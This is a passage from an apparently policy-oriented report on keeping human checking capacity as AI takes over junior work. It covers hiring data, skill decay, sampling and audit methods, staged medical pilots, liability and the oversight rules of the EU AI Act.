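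If the cut began in 2022, the first effects would appear in 2028 with a lag of six years, in 2032 with a lag of ten, and in 2037 with a lag of 15. Gan treats these dates as arithmetic and doesn't estimate how large the fall will be. The lag gives professions time to act before they run short, but it also delays any remedy. With a ten-year lag, a profession that noticed a shortage in 2035 and immediately hired more juniors would wait until 2045 for them to become senior.

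In any model where juniors become seniors, having fewer juniors eventually means having fewer seniors. Gan also predicts that each senior will be less skilled. A law firm could hire as many trainees as ever and still end up with worse partners if AI wrote all the trainees' drafts. In a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, by contrast, each person's knowledge is fixed, so automating junior work doesn't reduce the later supply of knowledgeable people. Nobody can test Gan's prediction yet, because people who started work after 2022 are still junior.

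### The missing junior loop and the codifier's curse

Catalini and colleagues call the loss of practice the "missing junior loop". In their version, experience grows by

δ × education^γ × (work + σ × simulation)^(1−γ) − d × experience

δ sets the overall pace of learning, and d is now the share of experience that fades. γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher in fields that depend more on theory. σ measures how realistic simulated practice is, so if σ is 0.5, two hours in a simulator teach as much as one hour of real work.

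The formula multiplies education by practice, so someone with no practice learns nothing useful, however long they study. Halving practice cuts learning by 13% in a theoretical field with γ at 0.8, and by 43% in a practical one with γ at 0.2. Catalini and colleagues give theoretical physics and entrepreneurship as examples, but they don't measure γ for any occupation. The formula also leaves out anything people learn by checking work, which matters a lot if reviewing becomes most of what juniors do.

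The "codifier's curse" affects people who are already experts. When a senior lawyer corrects an AI-written contract, the firm can record the correction and use it to train the next model, so the lawyer's checking helps to automate the lawyer's job. Refusing to make corrections wouldn't protect the job much, because another lawyer with similar knowledge could sell the same corrections.

This is bad for the lawyer's income, but it isn't necessarily bad for oversight. If the model learns to avoid the mistakes, the firm needs fewer checks. But if it learns to avoid only the mistakes the lawyer noticed, the firm could let the lawyer go too soon.

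### Whether firms are hiring fewer juniors

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP's records, which cover millions of American workers. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for changes at each firm.

Their August 2026 revision uses a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the change came mainly from less hiring rather than more departures.

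Gan describes a study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger that found a similar pattern in the résumés of about 65 million American workers. At firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend.

AI may not be the main reason that junior workers make up a smaller share of new hires, though. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The junior share of new hires has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries, according to Fortune (2026). But the jobs most exposed to AI are often ones that people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler accounted for both AI exposure and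 remote work, the apparent effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained. The decline also began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for remote work reduced the difference to 15 points, while controlling for education reduced it to 9. With both controls and one for interest rates, it was 8 points, small enough to be due to chance. The effect of education is hard to interpret because graduates may be struggling for some unrelated reason, or AI may be replacing the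 kind of knowledge that degrees teach. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Gan found no effect in a US government survey. Among people in the labour force, the likelihood of having a job had not fallen for those aged 22 to 30 in execution-heavy occupations, relative to older workers. The test could have detected a change of about 0.8 percentage points, but it misses people who never got into the occupation, the group in which the other studies find the problem.

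International results are mixed too. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites evidence that junior employment or hiring fell in Sweden. It also cites a study of 110 economies in which job adverts declined in occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

In July 2026, US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row of contraction (Richardson, *Canaries Dashboard*). The October update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab shows substantial losses among young software developers and customer service workers, but gains among young home health aides.

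The future supply of checkers depends less on why junior hiring has declined than on whether the decline lasts. A profession that hires fewer juniors because of remote work will still run short of seniors. But the numbers so far suggest a fairly modest shortage. If entry to exposed occupations stayed 19% lower permanently, and becoming senior took ten years, Gan's equation would give about 10% fewer seniors by 2053. A tenfold increase in AI output would strain checking far more, and much sooner. The shortage would be serious if firms nearly stopped hiring juniors, which hasn't happened, or if seniors also became much less skilled.

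### What happens when experts stop practising

Experienced people can lose skill too. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe a study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After several centres introduced AI to help find them, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before.

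The study comes close to directly measuring how well people can check without the machine. But it compared periods before and after the change, and nobody assigned doctors to AI at random. The patients may have differed between the periods, or doctors may have put less effort into procedures without AI, so lost skill may not explain all of the fall.

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of manual landing performance than total flying experience. In simulator tests, pilots retained their physical control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flying needs. A review of research on unused skills also found that cognitive and accuracy-based skills fade faster than physical ones. That is discouraging for office work, where most checking depends on thinking and accuracy.

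AI can also help beginners. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity far more for novices than for experienced staff, partly by passing on the habits of the best workers. But novices who give better answers with the assistant may not be learning to give them without it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested learning directly in people using a new programming library, and found that how much they learned depended on how they used the AI.

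### How much skill to keep in reserve

Gan and Gan ask what happens if an organisation relies on an automated checker and the checker fails, for example because it goes offline or because the work changes so much that the checker no longer covers it. In their model, the checker and trained people each supply evidence about whether an item contains an error. The organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for by weighing the expense against the harm from missed errors.

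A simulation with invented settings compares three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each has gone a long time without a failure.

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

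The organisation with the best checker does not have its staff practise routinely, because greater human skill would catch very few additional errors while the checker works. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff catch little more than the 12.6% of errors that people without special training would catch.

This can still be a sensible choice. Over a long period that includes checker failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. But it misses more during the failures themselves, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Its policy therefore works badly if errors cluster when the checker is down, for example because one software update both disables the checker and introduces bugs.

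In the model, a better tool erodes skill when it makes an extra unit of human skill less useful. It always makes skill less useful if reviewers wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of sound items, or if the working checker and untrained staff together catch at least half the errors. With a stricter limit on false alarms and a weak checker, the tool and human skill can each make the other more valuable. Skill also survives if training replaces the lost practice, or if people are good at finding what the tool misses.

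An organisation can measure its reserve by testing reviewers without the tool. Gan and Gan use a standard score from the study of detection:

d′ = z(share of faulty items flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Staff who flag 50% of faulty items and 5% of sound ones score 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. To flag 90% of faulty items with the same false alarms, they would need a score of 2.926. Skill in the model is the square of this score, so it would have to rise from 2.71 to 8.56. Untrained people have a skill of 0.25, and after subtracting that from both figures, the staff would need about 3.4 times as much trained skill.

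Such tests need many items to detect small declines in skill. With 100 faulty and 100 sound items, the squared score has a standard error of about 0.8. The organisation could tell that it was far short of its target, but not that its staff had declined by 0.37 since the last test, the loss Gan and Gan's illustration gives for one period without practice.

New training also comes too late to help at first. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. An organisation that needs a skill level of 1 throughout must start with

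1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

or 37% more than the minimum. It can hold less if it has already scheduled training that will finish in time. It could also accept more false alarms during a failure. Letting staff flag 20% of sound items instead of 5% would raise the best-equipped organisation's detection from 21.5% to 50.6% without any more skill, though the staff would hold up much more good work.

Requiring every organisation to catch at least half of errors during a failure would add nothing to total costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. So in this model, better tools lower the overall cost of checking but make it more expensive to guarantee that people can take over.

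### Other ways to learn

People can also practise outside paid work. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Catalini and colleagues think AI could create realistic, personalised exercises that teach faster than waiting for the right case to turn up at work.

However, simulated practice needs somebody to know the right answer. A trainee radiologist can read a thousand old scans and compare each reading with what doctors later found, but a trainee merger adviser reading old memos has no such answers to compare against. Simulation will therefore probably work best for training people to check work that is already fairly easy to check.

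Juniors might also learn by reviewing AI's work. Grain inspectors become experts mainly by inspecting grain, and they aren't expected to have grown it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers found many more hidden defects after learning how their earlier solutions had done. But a junior who approves a faulty contract and never hears about it again learns nothing, or wrongly concludes that the contract was fine. An employer would have to arrange the feedback, perhaps by having a senior lawyer review some of the same contracts.

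Aviation shows that a profession can preserve a skill that machines have mostly taken over, but that encouragement may not be enough. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often they did. Under stricter rules, US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass a test every year. Such measures cost money, and in most offices no regulator requires them.

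Perhaps the best reply is that AI checks may improve faster than human skill declines. In Gan's equations, most of the fall in the number of senior workers comes in the 2030s or later, and AI reviewers will probably be far better by then. For payroll and much of programming, machines may well need so little help that a shortage of human experts does little harm.

The reply is weaker for work without a reliable test. Someone has to establish that the AI reviewer is good, and an exam made of known faults can't include those that no expert has recognised. A shortage of people able to check would also make human checks more expensive. Cao argues that even professions that check carefully today might then find fewer checks worth paying for.

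### Which occupations depend most on practice

An occupation that trains people on the job risks running short of checkers only if AI takes over the work its juniors practise on. Electricians, for example, learn mostly on the job, but AI isn't doing their wiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. The supply of checkers is probably most at risk where juniors start with work that relies on codified knowledge and later move to work that relies on tacit knowledge.

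The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Occupation | What juniors practise on | Is AI taking it over? | Other ways to learn | Risk to the supply of checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger advisers | Financial models and first drafts | Increasingly | Few, because outcomes are hard to interpret | High |
| Lawyers | Research, document review, drafting | Increasingly | Reviewing drafts with a senior lawyer | High |
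| Software developers | Small fixes and features | Largely | Finding planted bugs, with quick feedback | Moderate |
| Radiologists | Ordinary scans | Partly | Old scans with known results | Moderate |
| Surgeons and electricians | Supervised physical work | Hardly | Simulators, for some procedures | Low for now |
| Payroll clerks | Routine payroll runs | Largely | Written rules and worked examples | Low, since software can do most checks |

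Software developers would rate higher if the table covered only the number of juniors, since early-career jobs in software have already declined sharply. But a developer can plant a bug in an old program, give the program to a trainee and show them within the hour what they missed. A law firm can run a similar exercise by removing a clause, though a partner has to spend time explaining why the clause mattered.

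## Matching oversight to the kind of work

Skilled reviewers are likely to be scarce whatever the professions do about training, so employers have to decide where to use them. A partner who spends the morning rereading payslips has less time to review a merger memo. How much review a task deserves depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do, but the type of review that works depends on how people can tell good work from bad.

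### Work that machines can check

Suppose a firm pays 10,000 people each month. Software can compare every payslip with the timesheet and the pay rules, and hold back any that don't match. If it holds back 2% and a clerk needs three minutes to check each one, the clerk will spend ten hours a month on them, compared with 500 hours to check every payslip.

This works well for mistakes that break a rule in the software, but it can miss an invented employee. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. The clerk should therefore also check a few payslips that passed, because mistakes that the software has no rule for will appear only there.

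Strict settings bring more false alarms. If the software holds back 10% of payslips, the clerk has 50 hours of exceptions.

### Work that people can judge one item at a time

Some work needs a person to read it, but there is too much for anyone to read it all. Replies to customers are an example. Here the best approach is usually to read a random sample. If a share p of the replies contains an error, the chance that n randomly chosen replies are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, that must fall to 5%, which gives

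n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The last column of the table allows for reviewers who miss half the errors in front of them, which halves p.

| Error rate | Sample needed if reviewers catch every error | Sample needed if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 599,145 |

Half may be generous, given how many errors people missed in the experiments on reviewing AI work.

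Sampling measures the error rate but removes few of the errors. If 1% of a company's 10,000 replies are wrong, a random sample of 299 will contain about three of the 100 bad ones. The other 97 will go out unless the company works out what caused those three and looks for others with the same cause. It would have to read 90% of the replies to catch 90% of the errors by random selection alone.

Oversight can work better if the AI system, or a second one, gives each output a useful confidence score. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends every low-confidence output to a reviewer and spot-checks a random few of the rest. If 5% of the rest are spot-checked, each error found represents about 20 errors among them, so the method counts it as 20. If too many errors are going uncaught, the method raises the confidence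 score below which every output is reviewed.

The user chooses α, the share of errors that may escape review. Over a long run, the actual share is within

(1/η + 1/γ) / N

of α, where γ is the spot-check rate, η is how sharply the threshold moves after each error, and N is the expected number of errors the AI makes. With γ at 0.05 and η at 0.1, the top of the fraction is 30. After 3,000 errors the share is within one percentage point of the target, but after 30 errors the formula guarantees nothing. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant for rare errors, which limits the escaped errors as a share of all outputs instead.

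The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are useless, although reviewers then have to read far more. The guarantee also assumes that reviewers are always right. An error that a reviewer reads and approves doesn't count as having escaped, so a firm could meet its target while plenty of bad work goes out.

Sampling also works badly when errors are rare and catastrophic. If one instruction in 100,000 would wreck a chemical plant, a reviewer would need to check about 300,000 to have a good chance of finding a bad one, and by then the plant would have received about three. Such a plant needs a mechanical limit that blocks dangerous instructions, or a person who approves each one. Sampling can also miss errors that cluster. For example, a payroll system that mishandles leap years will pass any sample taken in 2027, which is not a leap year. And a larger sample doesn't help if nobody can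 judge the sampled items.

### Work whose results arrive late

Reviewing a sample of loan approvals can show whether a model followed the bank's rules, but not which borrowers will repay. While the bank waits to find out, it can limit the damage from bad approvals by starting with few loans and keeping good records.

Utah is trying a staged release in medicine. The state allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Under the contract, Healthesystems reports, a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision after it is made. Later, the company plans to have doctors review a random 10%, a co-founder told Fortune (2026).

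If doctors find no serious errors among the first 250 patients, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.2%, which still allows for 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. If they find none among 1,250 patients, the upper limit falls to 0.24%, or 240 errors in 100,000 renewals. If doctors sample 10% of renewals and one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, they will have a 95% chance of sampling a dangerous one only after about 30,000 renewals, by which time about 30 patients will have received one.

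About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the pilot was still in its first stage and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It had little evidence on benefits. In July, Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) reported that the board nevertheless wanted the pilot halted. By October, the state had pilots with four companies, and two health systems had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). One of the four, Nolla Health, is allowed to issue initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

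Treating acne probably suits a staged release better than treating high blood pressure does. A patient can see within months whether an acne treatment is working, while a poorly chosen blood pressure drug may cause harm over many years. Doctors in the Doctronic pilot are checking whether they agree with the AI, which is quick but doesn't show how the patients will fare.

A staged release works only if the results of one stage arrive before the next begins. If loans take five years to go bad and a bank doubles its AI lending every year, it will be making 32 times as many loans by the time the first results come in. The bank could grow more slowly and earn less, or watch for early signs of default, such as missed payments.

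The bank can rely on a model more when it can reverse the decisions. It can lower a credit limit next month, but it can't take back a 30-year mortgage because it no longer trusts the model. Users also seem to care about whether mistakes can be undone. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites a case study in which many people liked AI agents for repetitive, low-risk jobs but distrusted them with complex medical and financial decisions, especially when nobody could correct a mistake.

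Records make it possible to learn from outcomes that take years to arrive. If a borrower defaults in 2031, the bank will want to know which version of the model approved the loan, what information it had, and whether anyone reviewed the decision. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on AI in office work, says an audit trail should show what people checked, who checked it, and how confident they were. A single default doesn't prove that a decision was bad, but with enough records the bank can compare default rates between versions. The records take up storage and create a privacy risk, since the bank has to keep personal details for years.

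### Work with no agreed standard

Neither samples nor records help much with a merger memo, because experts disagree about it and no later result shows who was right. The client can at least keep someone in charge who knows the business and will still be there to answer for the decision. AI can do the parts that somebody can check, such as compiling the target's past sales.

A second opinion is more useful if the second adviser hasn't seen the AI's memo, since people tend to stay close to a draft they have read. If the two disagree, the client will know which assumption to ask about, even without knowing who is right. A second AI system may make the same mistakes as the first.

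The client can also check how well the people responsible understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. An independent auditor picks a piece of research and asks the team to explain it without help from AI, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team gets too little notice to cram. If nobody can explain an important part, the company pauses every release that depends on it.

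Auditors would choose some projects at random. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. The scheme is only a proposal, and a team can understand its work perfectly and still be wrong. But a client could easily use the same idea by asking an adviser to defend a memo without a computer.

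Sometimes the best choice is not to automate. Handing a decision to an AI system is hard to justify when a mistake would be grave and irreversible and nobody could recognise it beforehand. A person's decision would be just as hard to check, and not necessarily better, but a widely used AI system can repeat one mistake across thousands of clients.

### Making outputs easier to check

An employer can also change the work so that it falls into a category that is easier to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets the rule that "verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance". This is nearly impossible to meet literally, since accepting something takes one click, but making verification easier is still a good aim.

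Suppose a memo contains 40 factual claims, and a reviewer needs eight minutes to find the source of each. If every claim links to the exact passage, two minutes per claim may be enough, which saves four hours in total. The links help only if the reviewer opens them. Unopened links may make a wrong answer more convincing, as cited sources may have done in the dermatology experiment.

Splitting the work into steps lets different people check different parts and catches mistakes before later steps build on them. But the parts must also be consistent with each other. A sales forecast may assume that prices will rise while the cost estimate assumes that they will fall. Five parts form 10 pairs that could conflict, and ten parts form 45, so very small steps can create more checking than they save.

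Reviewers can use an AI's stated assumptions to decide what to question. However, the evidence from the web-research studies is mixed, and the AI can list only the assumptions it has noticed.

Catalini and colleagues suggest tamper-evident records of which model did the work, which tools it used and who approved it. Software can easily check these records, which would expose a forged approval but not bad advice in a memo.

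These measures have drawbacks besides the time they take. A consultant who has to source every sentence may leave out a valuable hunch, and a fixed form has no place for a problem nobody expected. Rewarding work for being easy to check can also lead people to neglect work that is harder to check, as with the bonus per ledger.

### Licences, signatures and audits

Long before AI, buyers relied on institutions when they couldn't check what they were buying. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) take from Darby and Karni three conditions under which such institutions tend to appear. Sellers must be able to claim much more than buyers can verify, the market must be large enough to cover the fixed cost of certification, and buyers must be able to coordinate. Patients meet these conditions fairly well,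 since there are millions of them and governments act on their behalf, but family firms that each buy one merger memo in a lifetime do not.

Licensing checks a person mostly before they do the work. It works because a doctor who passed difficult exams last year will probably still know the material this year. An update can change an AI system overnight, so licensing AI would require a new test for each version. Even then, the test could cover only work that examiners know how to mark.

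Requiring someone to sign off on work gives them a reason to check it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. McGurk and Khachaturov think accountability will remain valuable in professions such as law and medicine, because rules there require a licensed person to take responsibility even when AI does the work. They also warn of "liability laundering", in which it becomes unclear who really bears the risk.

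An audit usually checks a sample of the records and reviews the process that produced them, so it has the weaknesses of both methods.

### Making firms pay for unchecked work

The case for liability is that firms check too little when other people bear the cost of their mistakes. Suppose a check costs $50 and cuts the chance of a $10,000 mistake from 5% to 1%. It prevents $400 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes will do the check, but a firm that pays for only a tenth will skip it, because spending $50 would save it only $40 on average.

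Catalini and colleagues would make firms that use AI bear the expected cost of the harm it causes, through strict liability, compulsory insurance or capital requirements. Firms running agents above a certain level of autonomy would have to post financial guarantees. Jane Wu, one of Catalini's co-authors, told a California state senator's town hall in July that liability for unchecked output would make safety a competitive advantage (*Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, 2026).

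Insurers could do some of the supervising by charging more to firms that check less. Catalini and colleagues want regulators to require the incident reports and records of what the AI did that insurers need to set prices. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest harms, and they expect the business to concentrate in a few firms with enough money to pay when the work causes harm.

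Liability is also limited because a court has to judge the work too. If an AI system underpays 500 people, a judge can establish the loss from the payslips. If it recommends a merger that goes badly, the client has to prove that the advice was wrong and that better advice would have led to a better result. So the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the work that is hardest to check. A penalty for failing to check would be easier to enforce, since a court would only have to establish whether a check took place. But firms could comply by paying someone to approve the work without reviewing it.

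A person who reviews an AI's work may end up with the blame when it fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a loan-servicing agent that froze customers' accounts. A human reviewer had approved the freezes at a rate of 300 proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The book uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system's failure without the power or information to prevent it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in older disasters, including Chernobyl, where much of the blame fell on the plant's operators.

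People in this position may not shift the blame to the AI or its developer either. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had people oversee an AI system that left them with six, four, two or only one possible action. The number of options made no difference to how responsible they considered the AI or its developer.

This is a better objection to making the reviewer liable than to making the firm liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the firm must answer for the frozen accounts, whoever clicked "approve", and should fix the step where the agent first drew a bad inference about the customer. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's owner and its reviewer. If the firm is liable, it has a reason to give the reviewer more than 96 seconds. Asking reviewers to sign is fair to them only if they have the time to check, the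 skill to notice a mistake and the authority to say no.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most general rule on human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Providers must enable them to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much.

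Making overseers aware of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. Gan and Gan cite a review which found that training and instructions had not prevented the bias, even among experts. They also note that the Act requires firms to choose competent overseers but doesn't specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), nobody has settled what "effective" oversight means or how to test for it.

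These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The rules for most stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to the law firm Cooley. One reason for the delay is late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

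Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but doesn't mention checkability. A system that marks multiple-choice exams and one that ranks job applicants could therefore face similar demands, even though the marks are far easier to check than the ranking. A regulator could treat checkability as part of the "context of use", because the right to override an output is of little use to someone who can't tell whether it is wrong.

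The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. This suits the task because people can compare two photographs, though the same resemblance may fool both checkers. The Act also exempts some narrow procedural tasks. Many of these are probably easy to check, but the exemption depends on how little risk they pose.

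Professional rules mostly follow risk as well. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, approved an AI-driven law firm called Garfield on several conditions. The SRA says the system takes a step only when the client approves it, and the firm monitors claims more closely during the launch. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The system also can't propose case law, because it might invent cases. This rule prevents one of the legal mistakes that are easiest to check for, but solicitors must still judge whether a claim is worth pursuing, which is harder.

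Utah's agreement with Doctronic comes closer to basing oversight on whether the work can be checked. The AI may only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, so a reviewer can compare the renewal with the original prescription, and it may not change a treatment plan. But the ban on controlled drugs is based on harm rather than checkability. Bodkin and colleagues report that American banking regulators revised their guidance on checking financial models in 2026 and left out generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore have detailed guidance for checking a conventional credit-scoring formula, but that document gives them none for checking an AI agent that writes the credit report.

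### When checking does more harm than good

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act overregulates and places excessive requirements on high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment mostly provided more time.

There is a good argument against requiring human review of every AI decision where people were making more mistakes than the AI. Suppose an insurer's staff get 4% of claims wrong and an AI system gets 1% wrong. A new rule requires a full human review of each AI decision, which cuts the AI's error rate to 0.5% but is so expensive that the insurer uses AI for only a quarter of its claims. Staff handle the rest as before. The overall error rate is 0.25 × 0.5% + 0.75 × 4%, or about 3.1%. Without the rule, the insurer could have used AI for every claim and got 1% wrong. Delays caused by review can also do harm. A patient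 who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets while a correct renewal waits for a doctor's approval.

The argument depends on knowing the error rates of both the staff and the AI, and employers often know neither. They rarely sample their staff's work as carefully as the AI's. To tell a 2% error rate from a 1% one with reasonable confidence, an insurer would need to check about 2,300 claims handled by each. The choice of measure also matters, because an AI scored on its agreement with doctors can never appear better than they are. Doctronic, for example, says its AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune.

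An AI with a lower average error rate can also make worse mistakes. If the staff's 4% are small overpayments and the AI's 1% are refusals to pay for urgent surgery, the insurer should keep reviewing the refusals and let the AI pay small claims unchecked. Where the AI does better both on average and in the worst cases, as Waymo's crash record so far suggests for driving, having a person watch every decision probably adds little. Nobody has measured the error rate of either people or AI for merger advice, so we can't use this comparison to conclude that it is safe to stop checking.
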